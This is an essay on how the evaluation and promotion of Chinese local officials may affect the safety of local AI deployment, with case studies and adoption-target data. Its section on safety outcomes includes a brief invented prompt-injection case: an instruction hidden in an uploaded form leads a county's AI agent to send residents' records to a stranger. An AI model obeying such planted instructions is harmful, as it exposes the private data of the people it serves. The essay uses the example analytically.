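# How the evaluation of Chinese officials affects the safety of local AI deployment

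## How local officials in China are evaluated, and their part in deploying AI

China is formally a unitary state. Beijing makes the laws and national plans, and the provinces hold only the powers it delegates to them. In practice, local governments do most of the governing. They run schools and hospitals, court investors and police the streets, and their share of public spending is higher than in many federal democracies, according to *Local Governance in China*. The Communist Party holds this system together largely by managing its officials. It appoints local leaders from above, sets their targets, scores them every year, and uses the scores to help decide bonuses, promotions and punishments. Researchers call this cadre evaluation. A cadre is any Party or state official whom the Party's personnel system manages.

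The same leaders decide much of how AI is deployed in Chinese streets, offices and hospitals. Research on growth, pollution and industrial accidents gives reason to suspect that the way officials are evaluated makes this deployment less safe. Very little of that research concerns AI, so the argument relies largely on analogy.

### Who appoints whom

Government in China has five tiers: centre, provinces, prefectures, counties and townships. Teets (2024), in *Paralysis versus Obedience*, counts 334 prefecture-level units, 2,862 county-level units and 41,034 townships beneath the thirty-odd provinces. Below the townships are some 700,000 villages, which formally govern themselves and are not a tier of the state. Cities can belong to different tiers. Beijing and Shanghai rank as provinces, while Wuhan, with more than ten million people, is at the prefecture level under Hubei province.

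Each tier has two chiefs. The government head (a governor, mayor or county head) runs the administration and is formally responsible for the economy. The Party secretary, who is the more senior, is responsible for Party affairs.

The Party's Organization Department appoints and reviews both. It is roughly a personnel office with authority over every important post, and its branches at each level manage the leaders one level below. The central department handles provincial leaders, provincial departments handle prefecture leaders, and so on down. A county secretary's career therefore depends on people in the prefecture, and hardly at all on the county's own residents. Economists and political scientists have long disputed whether high scores lead to promotion.

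### From a plan in Beijing to a county leader's score

Under China's target responsibility system, each level of government sets numerical targets for the level below, and a named leader is responsible for meeting each one. For example, if the central government's five-year plan includes a goal for industrial output, each level converts that goal into annual targets for the next. A province divides its target among its prefectures, and each prefecture divides its share among its counties.

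*State Capacity and Local Agent Control in China* (Edin, 2003) describes the performance contracts that party secretaries and township heads signed with their counties, based on fieldwork in twelve prosperous coastal counties between 1996 and 1999. Separate contracts covered industry, tax, family planning and social order. One Shandong township head pledged an output of 700 million yuan, sales of 830 million and a profit of 54 million, all figures taken from the county's annual plan. The contract also listed two building projects, one of them for making 8,000 tons of fire-resistant brick.

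Wang (2018) interviewed officials in four provinces for *Reassessing the Performance Evaluation System in the Xi Jinping Era* and found that prefecture-level cities in Hubei put their counties through a comprehensive yearly evaluation. Evaluators convert each target into points, add them up and rank the places against one another. Leaders' personal scores depend partly on the score of the place or office they run. In one Hubei county that Wang studied, 40 per cent of each leader's final mark came directly from the organisation's result. The grade goes into the official's personal file, and the rules cap the number of officials who can receive a top grade. In a Zhejiang county that Edin visited, evaluators rated 59 of 357 officials excellent, 292 competent and six lower.

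Wang's interviewees in junior posts described evaluation as a formality that required little more than a daily log, but a township head told Wang that the system was "almost killing cadres."

Nearly all the fieldwork on evaluation concerns counties and the tiers below them. Wang could not establish whether provinces apply a comprehensive scorecard to prefecture-level cities, though single-issue evaluations exist there. The best-known AI deployments are in large cities, and researchers know least about how the leaders of those cities are scored.

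### Ordinary, hard and veto targets

Edin's interviewees distinguished ordinary or "soft" targets, which carry little weight, from hard targets, which are mostly economic and count heavily towards both bonuses and political rewards. Tax revenue was a hard target everywhere Edin went. The Diplomat's *Changing Cadre Incentives* (2024) describes GDP growth as the most important hard target, and in many places as a veto target, which is stronger still.

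Some targets for local officials in China carry a "one-vote veto," which means that failing one cancels credit for everything else that year. Family planning and social order carried a veto nationwide in the 1990s, and counties could add their own. One Zhejiang county defined a failure of social order as an embezzlement of more than 200,000 yuan, a violent death, or a demonstration of more than 50 people. Another made cremation a veto target because graves were taking up land. Zhao (2016), a researcher at the State Council's research centre, found similar variation in a survey of townships. Twenty applied the veto to family planning, eighteen to public security and four to government revenue, and some applied it to the number of residents' petitions.

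That picture is out of date. Wang obtained the scorecards that Gong'an, a county in Hubei, used for its townships. The weight on economic development fell from 60 per cent in 2014 to 42 per cent in 2016, while the weight on Party-building, which includes anti-corruption work, rose from 15 to 27 per cent. Governments had also become wary of veto targets. Anhui province allowed only five, including production safety, and a leader who failed one usually dropped a tier in the awards rather than losing everything. One official told Wang that a county had lost a provincial honour over a veto target, but that its Party secretary and county head had still received 40,000 yuan each. Another said that all of their targets were hard targets.

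Wang concludes that the old ranking of targets no longer explains much, which is probably right about the weights in the counties studied. But measuring a target may not make it harder to evade. In Wang's own example of newly measured anti-corruption work, villages get two points for keeping a bulletin board up to date and one for recording the minutes of meetings, which they can easily earn without catching anyone for corruption.

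### Why officials carry out some policies and ignore others

*Selective policy implementation in rural China* (O'Brien and Li, 1999) is the classic account of this unevenness. In the 1990s, village and township officials pressed people hard to follow central policies on taxes, cremation and birth limits, but ignored central rules against overcharging villagers or using coercion. O'Brien and Li trace the difference to the way the Party manages cadres. An official answers to the level immediately above, which can count births and tax receipts far more easily than acts of restraint. The end of Mao-era mass campaigns also removed one way for ordinary people to put pressure on officials.

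Others doubt that measurement is the main problem. Edin argues that the centre controls its local agents well enough when it wants to, and that rules protecting villagers failed because Beijing ranked them below its other demands. O'Brien moved closer to this view in a later comment on the sociologist Xueguang Zhou, writing that the centre announces an impossible range of policies and that the system may depend on local officials ignoring many of them. An interview with the political scientist Vivian Zhan in the Current Digest of the Chinese Press (2026) goes further and describes selective enforcement as a deliberate way of governing.

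Better measurement should help if officials neglect AI safety rules because nobody can measure compliance. But if they neglect the rules because everyone understands that growth comes first, a new safety metric will change little until senior leaders visibly care about it.

### What local governments do with AI

The central government published its main AI strategy, the New Generation AI Development Plan, in 2017, and the provinces and cities have done much of the work since. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024), in *Development of New Generation of Artificial Intelligence in China*, found more than 6,000 local policies mentioning AI by May 2023. "National security" appears eight times in the 2017 plan and four times in all the provincial plans combined, which focus on using AI to grow the local economy. This difference in geopolitical language shows what the provinces wanted from AI, but it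 doesn't measure how carefully they supervise it.

Local governments pay for AI in several ways. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) describes a state that regulates AI companies while also investing in them and buying from them. Public bodies take minority stakes in the companies and procure their systems. Shenzhen has set aside up to 500 million yuan a year for developing and training models, with another 100 million each for using models and for applying AI in industries and research. Guizhou, a poor and mountainous province with cheap hydropower, offers data centres low-cost electricity and land, and both Tencent and Alibaba Cloud have set up there. Elsewhere, local state-owned companies build and own computing centres themselves.

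Local governments also decide where AI may operate, and the same official tends to both promote and supervise it. In 2022 Wuhan became one of the first Chinese cities to permit fully driverless commercial taxis on public roads, although no national law yet settled who was liable for a crash. The city issued the permits to the technology company Baidu, enlarged the test zones and promised to help the fleet grow. Shenzhen let the delivery company Meituan run commercial drone trials from 2021, two years before the national aviation regulator formally approved them. Cheng and Lim argue that cadre evaluation drives much of this leniency. It gives a local leader a visible achievement and the company an early market with little interference.

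The argument is plausible, but it rests on a few cases and on older scholarship about growth. Cheng and Lim do not try to quantify it, and nobody has shown how many points a mayor earns in evaluations for permitting driverless vehicles. The overlap of roles does not by itself make supervision lax, since a mayor who answers for traffic deaths as well as new industry has some reason to be careful.

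### What counts as an AI safety outcome

"Safety" here means the accidents, security breaches and wrongful decisions that AI causes in use, and how truthfully officials and companies report them.

The clearest local example is an outage in Wuhan. At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, cars from Baidu's driverless taxi service, Apollo Go, began to stop on the city's roads. Wuhan then had more than 1,000 of them, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Some passengers were stranded on an expressway, and there were minor collisions but no injuries. A traffic police officer put the number of affected cars at 100 or more, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The city's transport bureau, part of the same city government that had promised to help the fleet expand, opened an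 investigation and promised to publish the findings. Cars reappeared on some suburban roads in August, but by early September Baidu's service had still not disclosed what went wrong, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

A security breach could happen if a county gave an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own through other software) access to residents' records to process welfare claims. Someone could hide an instruction in an uploaded form that makes the agent send part of the database to a stranger. The public would notice a stalled taxi blocking a road, but the county may be the only party that learns of the leak.

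A wrongful decision can be even harder to notice. In another invented example, a resident appeals against a fine, an official asks a chatbot to draft the reply, the draft cites a rule that does not exist, and the official signs it. Quzhou Daily's *警惕患上“AI依赖症”* (2026), an article warning of "AI dependency" in a prefecture-level city in Zhejiang, reports that some cadres have gone from consulting AI tools to letting them write research reports, replies to the public and even policy, and that the tools' fabrications have begun to threaten official documents.

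### Three predictions

If researchers' findings about growth and pollution also apply to AI, local governments can be expected to race to deploy it. Superiors can count pilot zones, licences and fleets and compare the totals between neighbouring cities. Supervision is harder to count, so it would probably lag. The prediction would be weaker if localities waited for national rules before opening roads and services, or if the pace of deployment followed wealth and technical capacity and had no relation to what superiors score. Teets reports that in 2022, 59 per cent of local officials said they were "very likely" to try a policy innovation with a 70 per cent chance of success, down from 74 per cent in 2017. This caution is already one reason to doubt the prediction, because officials might hold back on AI. But they might also see deploying it as politically safe, because Beijing plainly wants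 it.

The next prediction is paper compliance, meaning that officials and companies will produce the records a safety rule requires without reducing the risk behind it. Filing an assessment earns the same credit whether or not anyone tested the system. The prediction would be wrong if inspectors who arrive unannounced find the backups, access controls and human supervisors listed in the files, or if places with complete files have fewer incidents in records that officials do not keep, such as insurance claims.

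Concealment is the last of the three. Officials have a reason to hide an AI incident only if it would lower their score, harm their career or embarrass them before superiors. Where AI safety doesn't affect the score, neglect is more likely than a cover-up. Under-reporting should therefore grow as penalties for incidents grow. Evidence against this prediction would include official counts that match those of hospitals, insurers and users, or reports that hold steady when penalties rise. The Wuhan police acknowledged the Apollo Go failure within hours, but this is only weak evidence against the prediction because a hundred cars had stopped in the road and the failure would have been hard to hide.

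## Does performance win promotion? The evidence on promotion tournaments

The expectation that cities will race to deploy AI rests on an older theory about Chinese officials, which economists call the promotion tournament. In this theory, leaders of the same rank compete for the few posts above them, and the Party promotes the best performers. For most of the reform era, that supposedly meant those whose economies grew fastest. Many researchers now assume the theory holds when they model how Chinese cities invest or sell land, but the evidence for it is mixed.

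### How a tournament produces effort

Tournament theory began with firms. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, asked what happens when an employer pays workers by rank instead of output. In the simplest version, which Maloney (2003) sets out in university lecture notes, two identical workers compete for a first prize, W₁, and a smaller second prize, W₂. Each worker's output is effort plus luck, and the worker with the higher output wins the first prize.

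Extra effort raises a worker's chance of winning, but each further unit costs more than the last. Both workers therefore add effort until the gain from one more unit equals its cost:

(W₁ − W₂) × g(0) = C′(e)

Here W₁ − W₂ is the gap between the prizes, and C′(e) is the cost of one more unit of effort at effort e. The term g(0) is how much that extra unit raises the chance of winning when the two workers exert equal effort. Formally, it is the probability density, at zero, of the difference between their luck. Effort rises with the prize gap and with g(0), which shrinks as luck matters more.

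Suppose the prize gap is worth 100, the cost of the next unit of effort equals the number of units already supplied, and the difference in luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. Then g(0) is about 0.04 and each worker supplies 4 units of effort. If the standard deviation doubles to 20, effort falls to 2 units for the same prize gap.

Ranking officials against each other helps when their superior cannot tell whether growth came from good leadership or a strong national economy, because a national boom raises growth in every province and cancels out in the comparison. It also gives officials a reason not to help each other. Only the difference in growth counts, so an official loses as much when a rival's growth rises by a percentage point as when growth in the official's own province falls by one.

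The formula also shows how the theory could fail in China. If superiors promote people for their connections, more growth barely changes an official's chance of promotion, and even an enormous prize produces little effort. Strictly, effort depends on what officials believe about their chances. They could chase growth for years in the mistaken belief that it wins promotion, and a study of who was promoted would not reveal that belief.

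### Provincial leaders: growth or connections

The best-known evidence for the theory is Li and Zhou's *Political turnover and economic performance* (2005). It followed top provincial leaders from 1979 to 1995 and compared their careers with their provinces' economic growth, both year by year and averaged over each leader's time in office. Its ordered probit model treats removal, staying at the same level and promotion as steps on one scale, and controls for age, education, length of service and experience in central government. Leaders whose provinces grew faster were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts.

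Su and Tao (2024), in *Meritocracy or Patronage?*, a book against the tournament theory, call these estimated effects substantial. They add that they and two colleagues could not reproduce the result in 2010 after correcting errors in the data. Their own analysis covers provincial leaders across four decades. An able person may both run an economy well and attract powerful patrons, so it is hard to tell which led to a promotion. Su and Tao therefore compare the same leader at different times, because a governor can gain or lose a patron when a new general secretary takes over without becoming any more or less able. They found no sign that growth helped leaders win promotion, in fast-growing periods or slow ones. Having worked closely with Deng Xiaoping, Jiang Zemin, Hu Jintao or Xi Jinping did help. Because most leaders serve only a few years in each post, this method could miss a modest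 effect of growth.

Shih, Adolph and Liu (2012) had already reached a similar conclusion about the Central Committee, the Party's body of senior officials. They estimated how members ranked against one another between 1982 and 2007, and found that connections improved a member's rank but found no evidence that fast growth did. At the 2002 Party congress, five years after Deng's death, members with ties to him through birthplace, college or workplace ranked 14 percentile points above the average. Members of Hu's Youth League faction ranked 7 points above the average. Ties to Jiang, the outgoing leader, brought no visible advantage.

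Connections are hard to measure, however, and the results depend on the method. Su and Tao describe two recent studies of the Central Committee that contradict each other. Francois, Trebbi and Xiao (2023) measured connections by membership of circles such as the Youth League or the Shanghai government, and estimated that membership raised the chance of promotion by 10 per cent. Fisman and colleagues (2020) looked for personal links to Politburo members, controlled for the general advantages of coming from a particular college or birthplace, and found that a link lowered the chance of promotion by 5 to 9 percentage points.

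Growth and connections may work together. Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim (2015) found that growth improved provincial leaders' chances of promotion far more if they already had ties to the top leadership. When growth was one standard deviation higher, the probability of promotion rose by 5.3 percentage points more for connected leaders than for unconnected ones. On this account, the top leaders run a tournament only among people they trust. Su and Tao object that other researchers have not reproduced the combined effect of growth and connections. They also doubt that an autocrat would want the most competent followers, since rivals will try to recruit the same people.

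### Cities and counties

The provincial dispute has limited bearing on AI, because city leaders, who answer to the province, issue the permits for driverless taxis. Landry, Lü and Duan (2018) compared Party secretaries and government heads at several levels and found that economic performance counted for more at the lower levels, even after accounting for political connections. This makes sense if the top leadership needs loyalty from the people closest to it but can ask county heads only for results.

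Researchers disagree most about prefectures, the tier that includes most large cities. In *Essays in Chinese political economy*, a 2020 doctoral thesis, Wiebe found no link between growth and promotion among prefecture leaders. The result held for different definitions of promotion, statistical models and measures of growth, and the anti-corruption campaign that began in 2012 made no difference. It also held for both connected and unconnected leaders, which counts against the idea that loyalists at this tier compete for promotion on growth. Wiebe then re-analysed five published papers, some of which had found a link, and concluded that the evidence for prefecture leaders did not hold up under reasonable changes to the models. Some of the positive findings came from data errors. Wiebe's summary for other researchers, quoted in *Replicating the literature on meritocratic promotion in China*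 (2021), was that "the literature is wrong."

Errors in a dataset do not always overturn the results based on it. Manso (2026), in *Are Princelings Truly Busted?*, checked an influential study of land sales to politically connected firms and found that nearly a third of its 1.2 million transactions were duplicates of other rows. The main finding held after the duplicates were removed. By Manso's account, Wiebe had earlier found a fault in the same study's record of mayors' promotions, and correcting it did not change the result either. But Wiebe's case also rests on the link between performance and promotion appearing in some reasonable models and not in others, which gives mayors little reason to count on it.

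Wiebe did find some evidence that county leaders compete for promotion on economic growth, in line with Landry and colleagues. Wiebe agreed with a reader who objected that this was only a correlation.

Su and Tao's account of the assessment procedure suggests why growth might matter so little. On the Party's 2009 form for senior officials, achievement is one of five headings, alongside virtue, ability, diligence and integrity. Peers and immediate subordinates fill in the grades. No rule links the grade to promotion, which the Party regulates separately. In Gansu, a poor province in the north-west, 98.92 per cent of 2,038 leading officials received one of the top two grades, "excellent" or "competent", in 2021, so being rated at least "competent" did little to set an official apart. "Excellent" is scarcer, and Gansu promised money and better prospects to officials who earned it three years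 running, so the grades may still have a small effect on promotion.

Superiors may also promote officials for results they never achieved. *The Limits of Meritocracy*, a study of mayors who enforced the one-child policy, compared the results the mayors reported with a measure they could not manipulate. Reported success predicted promotion, but the other measure did not. The researchers conclude that the government meant to reward merit but underestimated how hard merit was to verify. A mayor watching colleagues' careers could reasonably have learned to put reported results ahead of real ones.

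### After 2013: from starting policies to carrying them out

Growth is only one thing superiors might reward. In *Laboratories of Autocracy*, Luo, Wang and Yang (2025) asked whether the Party also promotes officials for the policies they adopt, and whether that changed after Xi Jinping took power in late 2012.

The researchers collected 3.7 million policy documents and government work reports, about 422,000 of them from the central government. Each prefecture publishes an annual report that opens with what it did in the previous year. From the reports for 2004 to 2020, the researchers extracted the names of specific policies, such as the "river chief scheme", and discarded slogans such as "promoting environmental protection". This left 115,679 policies. They then searched for each name in documents going back to 1980 to find out which government had used it first and which had followed. Local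 governments had started 82 per cent of these policies.

They then gave every prefecture two scores a year. The innovation score covers policies that began locally. For each policy, they divided the number of prefectures that eventually adopted it by the scored prefecture's place in the order of adoption, and averaged the results. If 200 prefectures end up with a policy, the first to adopt it earns 200 and the tenth earns 20. The compliance score works the same way for policies that began in Beijing.

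Chinese leaders rotate between posts, which let the researchers separate the leader's effect from the place's. Individual leaders accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation in innovation scores, and places for about 6 per cent. When a leader left a prefecture, the policies that leader had started there spread 41.6 per cent more slowly. Officials apparently promote their own policies and lose interest in their predecessors'.

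The researchers compared prefecture leaders who were promoted at the end of their terms with those who were not. Before 2013, an innovation score one standard deviation higher went with an 8.2 per cent higher likelihood of promotion, and the compliance score made no difference. After 2013, the link between innovation and promotion disappeared within about three years, while a compliance score one standard deviation higher went with a 7.8 per cent higher likelihood of promotion. Both results held after controlling for local GDP growth.

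Prefectures also followed central policy more closely after 2012. Policies with central backing rose from around 30 per cent of a typical prefecture's portfolio to 42 per cent, and the number of prefectures that a new central policy reached within three years nearly tripled from about ten. The wording of local documents also moved closer to the central text, even when the researchers left out the slogans. Part of the cause may be the Central Leading Groups, Party bodies that Xi began setting up in 2013 and that could push policy past the ordinary ministries. Policymaking became more centralised in the fields that had one of these groups.

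Luo and colleagues also report that growth predicted promotion among prefecture leaders from 2004 to 2020, though more weakly in recent years. Wiebe found no such link at the same tier in overlapping years. Either one of them is wrong, or the link is so weak that finding it depends on the choice of model. The compliance finding comes from the same kind of regression on the same kind of official, so it deserves the same suspicion until others have tested it. The evidence that prefectures changed what they did is stronger, because it does not depend on knowing why anyone was promoted.

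Another caution is that the compliance score captures early adoption as officials reported it, because the list of policies comes from local governments' own accounts of their year. To check whether localities were only going through the motions, Luo and colleagues looked separately at industrial policies that offered firms subsidies, where local governments had at least promised money, and found the same pattern as in the full sample. Industrial policies from the centre promoted industries that were 18 to 22 per cent less suited to the place than locally chosen ones, judging by existing supply chains and earlier private investment. Wind power, for example, first grew in the windy north-west, but after 2013 central directives pushed it into Hunan and Hubei, where weak wind and poor transmission lines produced what critics called "ghost wind farms."

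### Do rivals copy each other?

If promotion is a contest between neighbours, officials should be reluctant to adopt a rival's idea, because that would make the rival look good. Luo and colleagues tested this by treating two prefecture leaders as rivals when they had similar ages, ranks, education and career histories. Prefectures with similar incomes tended to have similar policies, but prefectures whose leaders were rivals had less similar ones, even when the researchers compared the same pair of prefectures under different leaders. Luo and colleagues also cite Beijing's refusal to adopt Shanghai's well-regarded auctions of car licence plates.

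Rivalry did reduce policy similarity in their data, but only very slightly. One standard deviation more rivalry lowered it by 0.2 per cent, while the same increase in economic similarity raised it by 2.5 per cent. In a separate test, more rivalry cut the probability that a prefecture would adopt another's policy by 1.2 per cent. Rivalry was most damaging between economically similar places, which have the most to learn from each other.

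The effect weakened considerably after 2013. Adopting a central policy gives no credit to a competitor, so rivalry doesn't discourage officials from doing it. A mayor might hesitate to copy a neighbour's pet project, but Beijing has promoted AI since at least the national plan of 2017. Rivalry between mayors should therefore do little to slow the spread of AI, and may speed it up if nobody wants to adopt late.

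### Avoiding blame

Some evidence supports another view, that the contest has largely ended and officials under Xi try above all to stay out of trouble. The reward for starting new policies disappeared, and where researchers still find a link between growth and promotion, it has weakened. Fewer local officials in Teets's surveys were willing to try a promising but uncertain policy in 2022 than in 2017. Luo and colleagues also note that locally invented policies now spread less overall, which they read as a sign that officials have less motivation to make policy.

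Gansu's grades fit this view better than they fit a tournament. About 22 of the 2,038 officials fell below "competent". A system that passes nearly 99 per cent of officials does little to identify the best, but it makes failure conspicuous, and officials with the lowest grade often face demotion or removal. Su and Tao likewise argue that cadre assessment exists mainly to make a huge bureaucracy carry out its basic duties.

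The evidence is thinner on whether officials mainly try to avoid blame. Compliance was still associated with promotion after 2013, so officials still had something to gain. Luo and colleagues also tested for punishment and found that neither the innovation score nor the compliance score predicted whether an official would face a corruption investigation, before or after 2013. However, the test does not cover other punishments, such as the reprimands and dismissals that follow an accident.

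An official can also want both promotion and protection from blame. Someone hoping for promotion has a reason to be among the first to carry out a central policy and to make sure superiors notice. Someone avoiding blame would rather adopt it when others do, keep close to the central wording and have the paperwork ready in case anything goes wrong. Both will deploy AI if Beijing asks for it, but they differ in how early they move and how they treat risk. The cautious official may refuse a pilot that could end in a public accident, but also has a reason to keep an accident quiet once it has happened.

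### What can carry over to AI

The strong version of the theory, in which mayors compete on growth and the mayor of the fastest-growing city is promoted, is a poor basis for predictions about AI. The evidence for it is weakest for prefecture leaders, who run most of the cities where driverless taxis and large computing centres operate. The evidence is somewhat stronger for county leaders, so the theory fits a county head who buys an AI system to improve an economic score better than it fits a big-city mayor.

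A narrower version of the claim has better support. Since 2013, superiors seem to have favoured officials who were early to adopt what Beijing was promoting and who put it in their reports. If this holds for AI, deployment should come in waves after central announcements, local plans should borrow the central language, and places with little use for the technology should adopt it anyway. The State Council's AI Plus programme of August 2025 is the kind of signal that should set off such a wave. This is still an inference, because Luo and colleagues' data end in 2020, before generative AI and AI Plus.

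Promotion does not easily explain some of the early cases. Shenzhen's drone deliveries and Wuhan's driverless taxis both started before national rules were in place. They look like local initiatives, which had stopped earning promotion years earlier. The two cities may have been early in carrying out the national AI plan and improvised only the methods, or their mayors may have wanted something other than promotion.

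Local governments may also chase growth for the tax revenue. Wiebe points out that a 1994 reform shifted revenue to the central government and left local governments short, which gave them a reason to pursue growth whether or not it helped their leaders' careers. A city that wants tax revenue from AI companies would compete for them even if this never helped a mayor win promotion. So a race to deploy AI would not by itself confirm the tournament theory, and changing the promotion rules might not stop the race.

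The narrower theory also does not imply that officials will neglect safety. The compliance score counts any policy that began in Beijing, so a rule on testing AI systems would count the same as a subsidy for buying them. If superiors reward early and visible compliance, they can reward it on safety too. Whether they do depends on how many of Beijing's demands concern safety, and on whether a mayor can show safety work in a report as easily as a fleet of self-driving taxis.

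## AI adoption and AI safety in officials' targets

Beijing conveys its priorities to mayors largely through targets, which often change as they pass down the levels of government. In the years of fast growth, provinces promised more growth than the central government had asked for, and cities promised more than their provinces. Researchers call this target amplification. If officials treat AI the same way, a moderate national goal could become extreme by the time it reaches a county head, leaving less time to check the systems.

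### Why growth targets rise on the way down

*Target Setting in Tournaments* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017), the main study of the pattern, compares growth targets at three levels of government. Li-An Zhou co-wrote both this paper and the 2005 study that linked growth to provincial promotions. The figures below come from the 2017 working paper, which became an article in the *Economic Journal* in 2019.

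For 2011 to 2015, the central government set a target of 7 per cent annual economic growth. Every province set a higher five-year target, and the provincial average was 10.7 per cent. Prefectures aimed higher still. In the annual plans for 2011, the central target was 8 per cent, the provincial average was about 11 per cent and the prefecture average was 13.7 per cent.

Li and colleagues regard growth targets as guidelines, no longer mandatory since the planned economy ended, so they use a version of the promotion tournament to explain why anyone would raise them. In their model, k prefecture leaders in one province compete for a single promotion worth V. Each chooses an effort x, which produces growth but reduces the leader's payoff by ½cx² (c is a constant). Each leader is scored on growth, and their chance of promotion is their score divided by the sum of all the leaders' scores. The province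 sets the target. By assumption, a higher target makes the scores more sensitive to growth, so leaders work harder.

The province cannot raise the target for ever, because leaders can give up on promotion and coast. Evenly matched leaders each win with probability 1/k, so competing pays only while V/k is at least ½cx². The province does best with a target that pushes its leaders exactly to that limit. At the limit, when a prefecture's growth rate rises by a hundredth (from 10 per cent to 10.1, say), its leader's score rises by this many hundredths:

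2k / (k − 1)

The model's result is 2.07 with 31 contestants and 2.22 with ten. Each contestant has a better chance of winning when there are fewer rivals, so a superior can demand more effort before anyone quits, and does so by setting a higher target. China has 31 provinces, but the average province has ten or eleven prefectures, and the average prefecture has eight or nine counties. The model therefore implies higher targets at each lower level of government.

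The data partly support this explanation. Provinces with more competing cities set lower targets. Each extra city among those that make up 70 per cent of a province's GDP was associated with a five-year target 0.13 percentage points lower. When Li and colleagues counted every city, the difference shrank to 0.03 points and could have been chance. The model also depends on growth winning promotion, and Wiebe's results cast doubt on this for the same leaders. In Li and colleagues' estimates, growth had no clear effect on the promotion of prefecture leaders until they controlled for post, age, education and time in office.

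Officials might also announce high targets to show loyalty. Li and colleagues tested this and found that prefecture leaders who set themselves higher targets were no more likely to be promoted. This weakens the loyalty explanation but doesn't rule it out, since leaders may still believe that high targets help them.

Amplification of growth targets faded quickly once the central government's priorities changed. In May 2014 Xi Jinping spoke of a "New Normal" of slower growth, and growth was to count for less in evaluations. The average prefecture target was 2.7 points above the average provincial one in 2011, but only 0.5 points above it in 2015. In 2015 some provinces set annual targets below the national one, which none had done since at least 1997. In a later paper disputing that growth targets are mere guidelines, Kefan Chen attributes more than 80 per cent of their measured effect to real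 economic activity, though Chen could not fully exclude manipulated data.

### What happened to the AI target

The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), the founding document of AI Plus, sets the national AI target. It calls for the rate of use of "new generation" smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The devices include AI phones and computers, connected cars, robots and wearables.

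Some provinces set targets above the national ones. Two months later, the Hunan Provincial People's Government's *The Implementation Plan for Implementing the State Council's "Artificial Intelligence+" Action* (2025) set 75 per cent for 2027. Chongqing, a city with the rank of a province, set targets of over 70 per cent by 2026 and over 80 per cent by 2027 in its AI Plus action plan, *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025). Its target for 2030, in Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), matches the national 90 per cent. Hubei aims for more than 80 per cent by 2028, according to Hubei Daily's *湖北印发深入实施“人工智能+”三年行动方案* (2026). The central government set no target for 2028, but a straight line between its 2027 and 2030 targets would pass through about 77 per cent.

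Fujian copied both national numbers, as GMT8 Press reported in *Fujian* (2025). So did Jiangsu, according to OurJiangsu's *Jiangsu releases AI plus Action Roadmap* and Xinhua's *China's Jiangsu unveils AI action plan to boost smart economy* (2026). Jilin's plan kept the 2030 figure, according to Yicai's *吉林：到2030年新一代智能终端、智能体等应用普及率超90％* (2026). The municipal government of Baotou, a steel city in Inner Mongolia, gave no number in its *包头市“人工智能+”行动实施方案（2026—2028年）* (2026).

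| Place | Date of plan | Target before 2030 | Target for 2030 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole country | August 2025 | over 70% by 2027 | over 90% | State Council |
| Hunan | October 2025 | over 75% by 2027 | over 90% | Hunan Provincial People's Government |
| Fujian | November 2025 | over 70% by 2027 | over 90% | GMT8 Press |
| Chongqing | December 2025, July 2026 | over 70% by 2026, over 80% by 2027 | over 90% | action plan, Chongqing Municipal Government |
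| Jiangsu | January 2026 | over 70% by 2027 | 90% | OurJiangsu, Xinhua |
| Baotou (prefecture level) | May 2026 | "significantly" higher by 2028 | no figure | Baotou Municipal Government |
| Hubei | October 2026 | over 80% by 2028 | not reported | Hubei Daily |
| Jilin | November 2026 | not reported | over 90% | Yicai |

The table is a sample that combines a few plans already known with the results of four keyword searches. Two of the searches included 75 or 80 per cent in their search terms, so the table probably over-represents places that raised the target.

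Even so, only two of the four places with a figure for 2027 went above Beijing's, and no place did so for 2030. Amplification of growth targets was stronger at its height, when every province aimed higher than the centre. This is partly because a province can always promise another point of growth, but a rate of use cannot exceed 100 per cent, and Beijing's 90 per cent target for 2030 leaves little room. It is easier to outbid Beijing by setting an earlier date, as Chongqing did when it promised to reach the national 70 per cent target a year early.

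Li and colleagues' theory does not explain Chongqing's target well. The city has no prefectures, and its 38 districts and counties compete directly with one another. With that many rivals, the theory would predict a cautious target. Chongqing says it wants to be a national centre for AI applications, and it may have chosen a bold target as an easy way to advertise that ambition. This would fit Luo and colleagues' finding that superiors favour early adopters of central policy, but this explanation is a guess about one city.

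The model predicts the highest targets below the provincial level, but the only government below that level in the sample is Baotou, which dropped the number. The table does not show whether counties receive an inflated figure.

### How officials count use

The State Council did not define the 70 per cent rate, and the wording can be read in several ways. The Chinese original covers smart devices, agents "and other applications" but does not specify whose use counts. Lin (2025), in *'AI+' Initiative to Reshape Economy and Society*, an article in the state-run Science and Technology Daily, took the rate to mean adoption of AI applications in six priority areas. Geopolitechs, a policy newsletter, took it to mean a share of the people in China.

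Local governments have added their own targets. China Daily (2026) reported that Zhejiang set a goal for the spread of AI devices among industrial firms with revenue of at least 20 million yuan a year. The headline goals in 上海市智能终端产业高质量发展行动方案（2026-2027年） (2025), a plan from Shanghai's economy and information technology commission, are at least ten million each of AI computers, AI phones and other new AI devices by 2027.

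Whether a place meets its AI adoption target can depend on how adoption is measured. Economic Daily's *“人工智能+”走向规模化落地* (2026) cites research showing that 93 per cent of surveyed Chinese workers used AI tools, and that dedicated AI apps had 440 million monthly users, a little under a third of the population. The survey figure already exceeds the 2030 target, while the app figure is less than halfway to the 2027 target.

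In November 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the central planning agency, put AI's overall penetration in key industries above 80 per cent, according to Economic Information Daily's *从“用得上”到“用得好”* (2026). The article gives no method for the figure, and the commission used a different term from the one in the target, so the figure and the target may not be comparable. If they are, China met its 2027 goal more than a year early, and the raised local targets were hardly ambitious. The commission also coordinates AI Plus, so it is responsible for the progress it announced.

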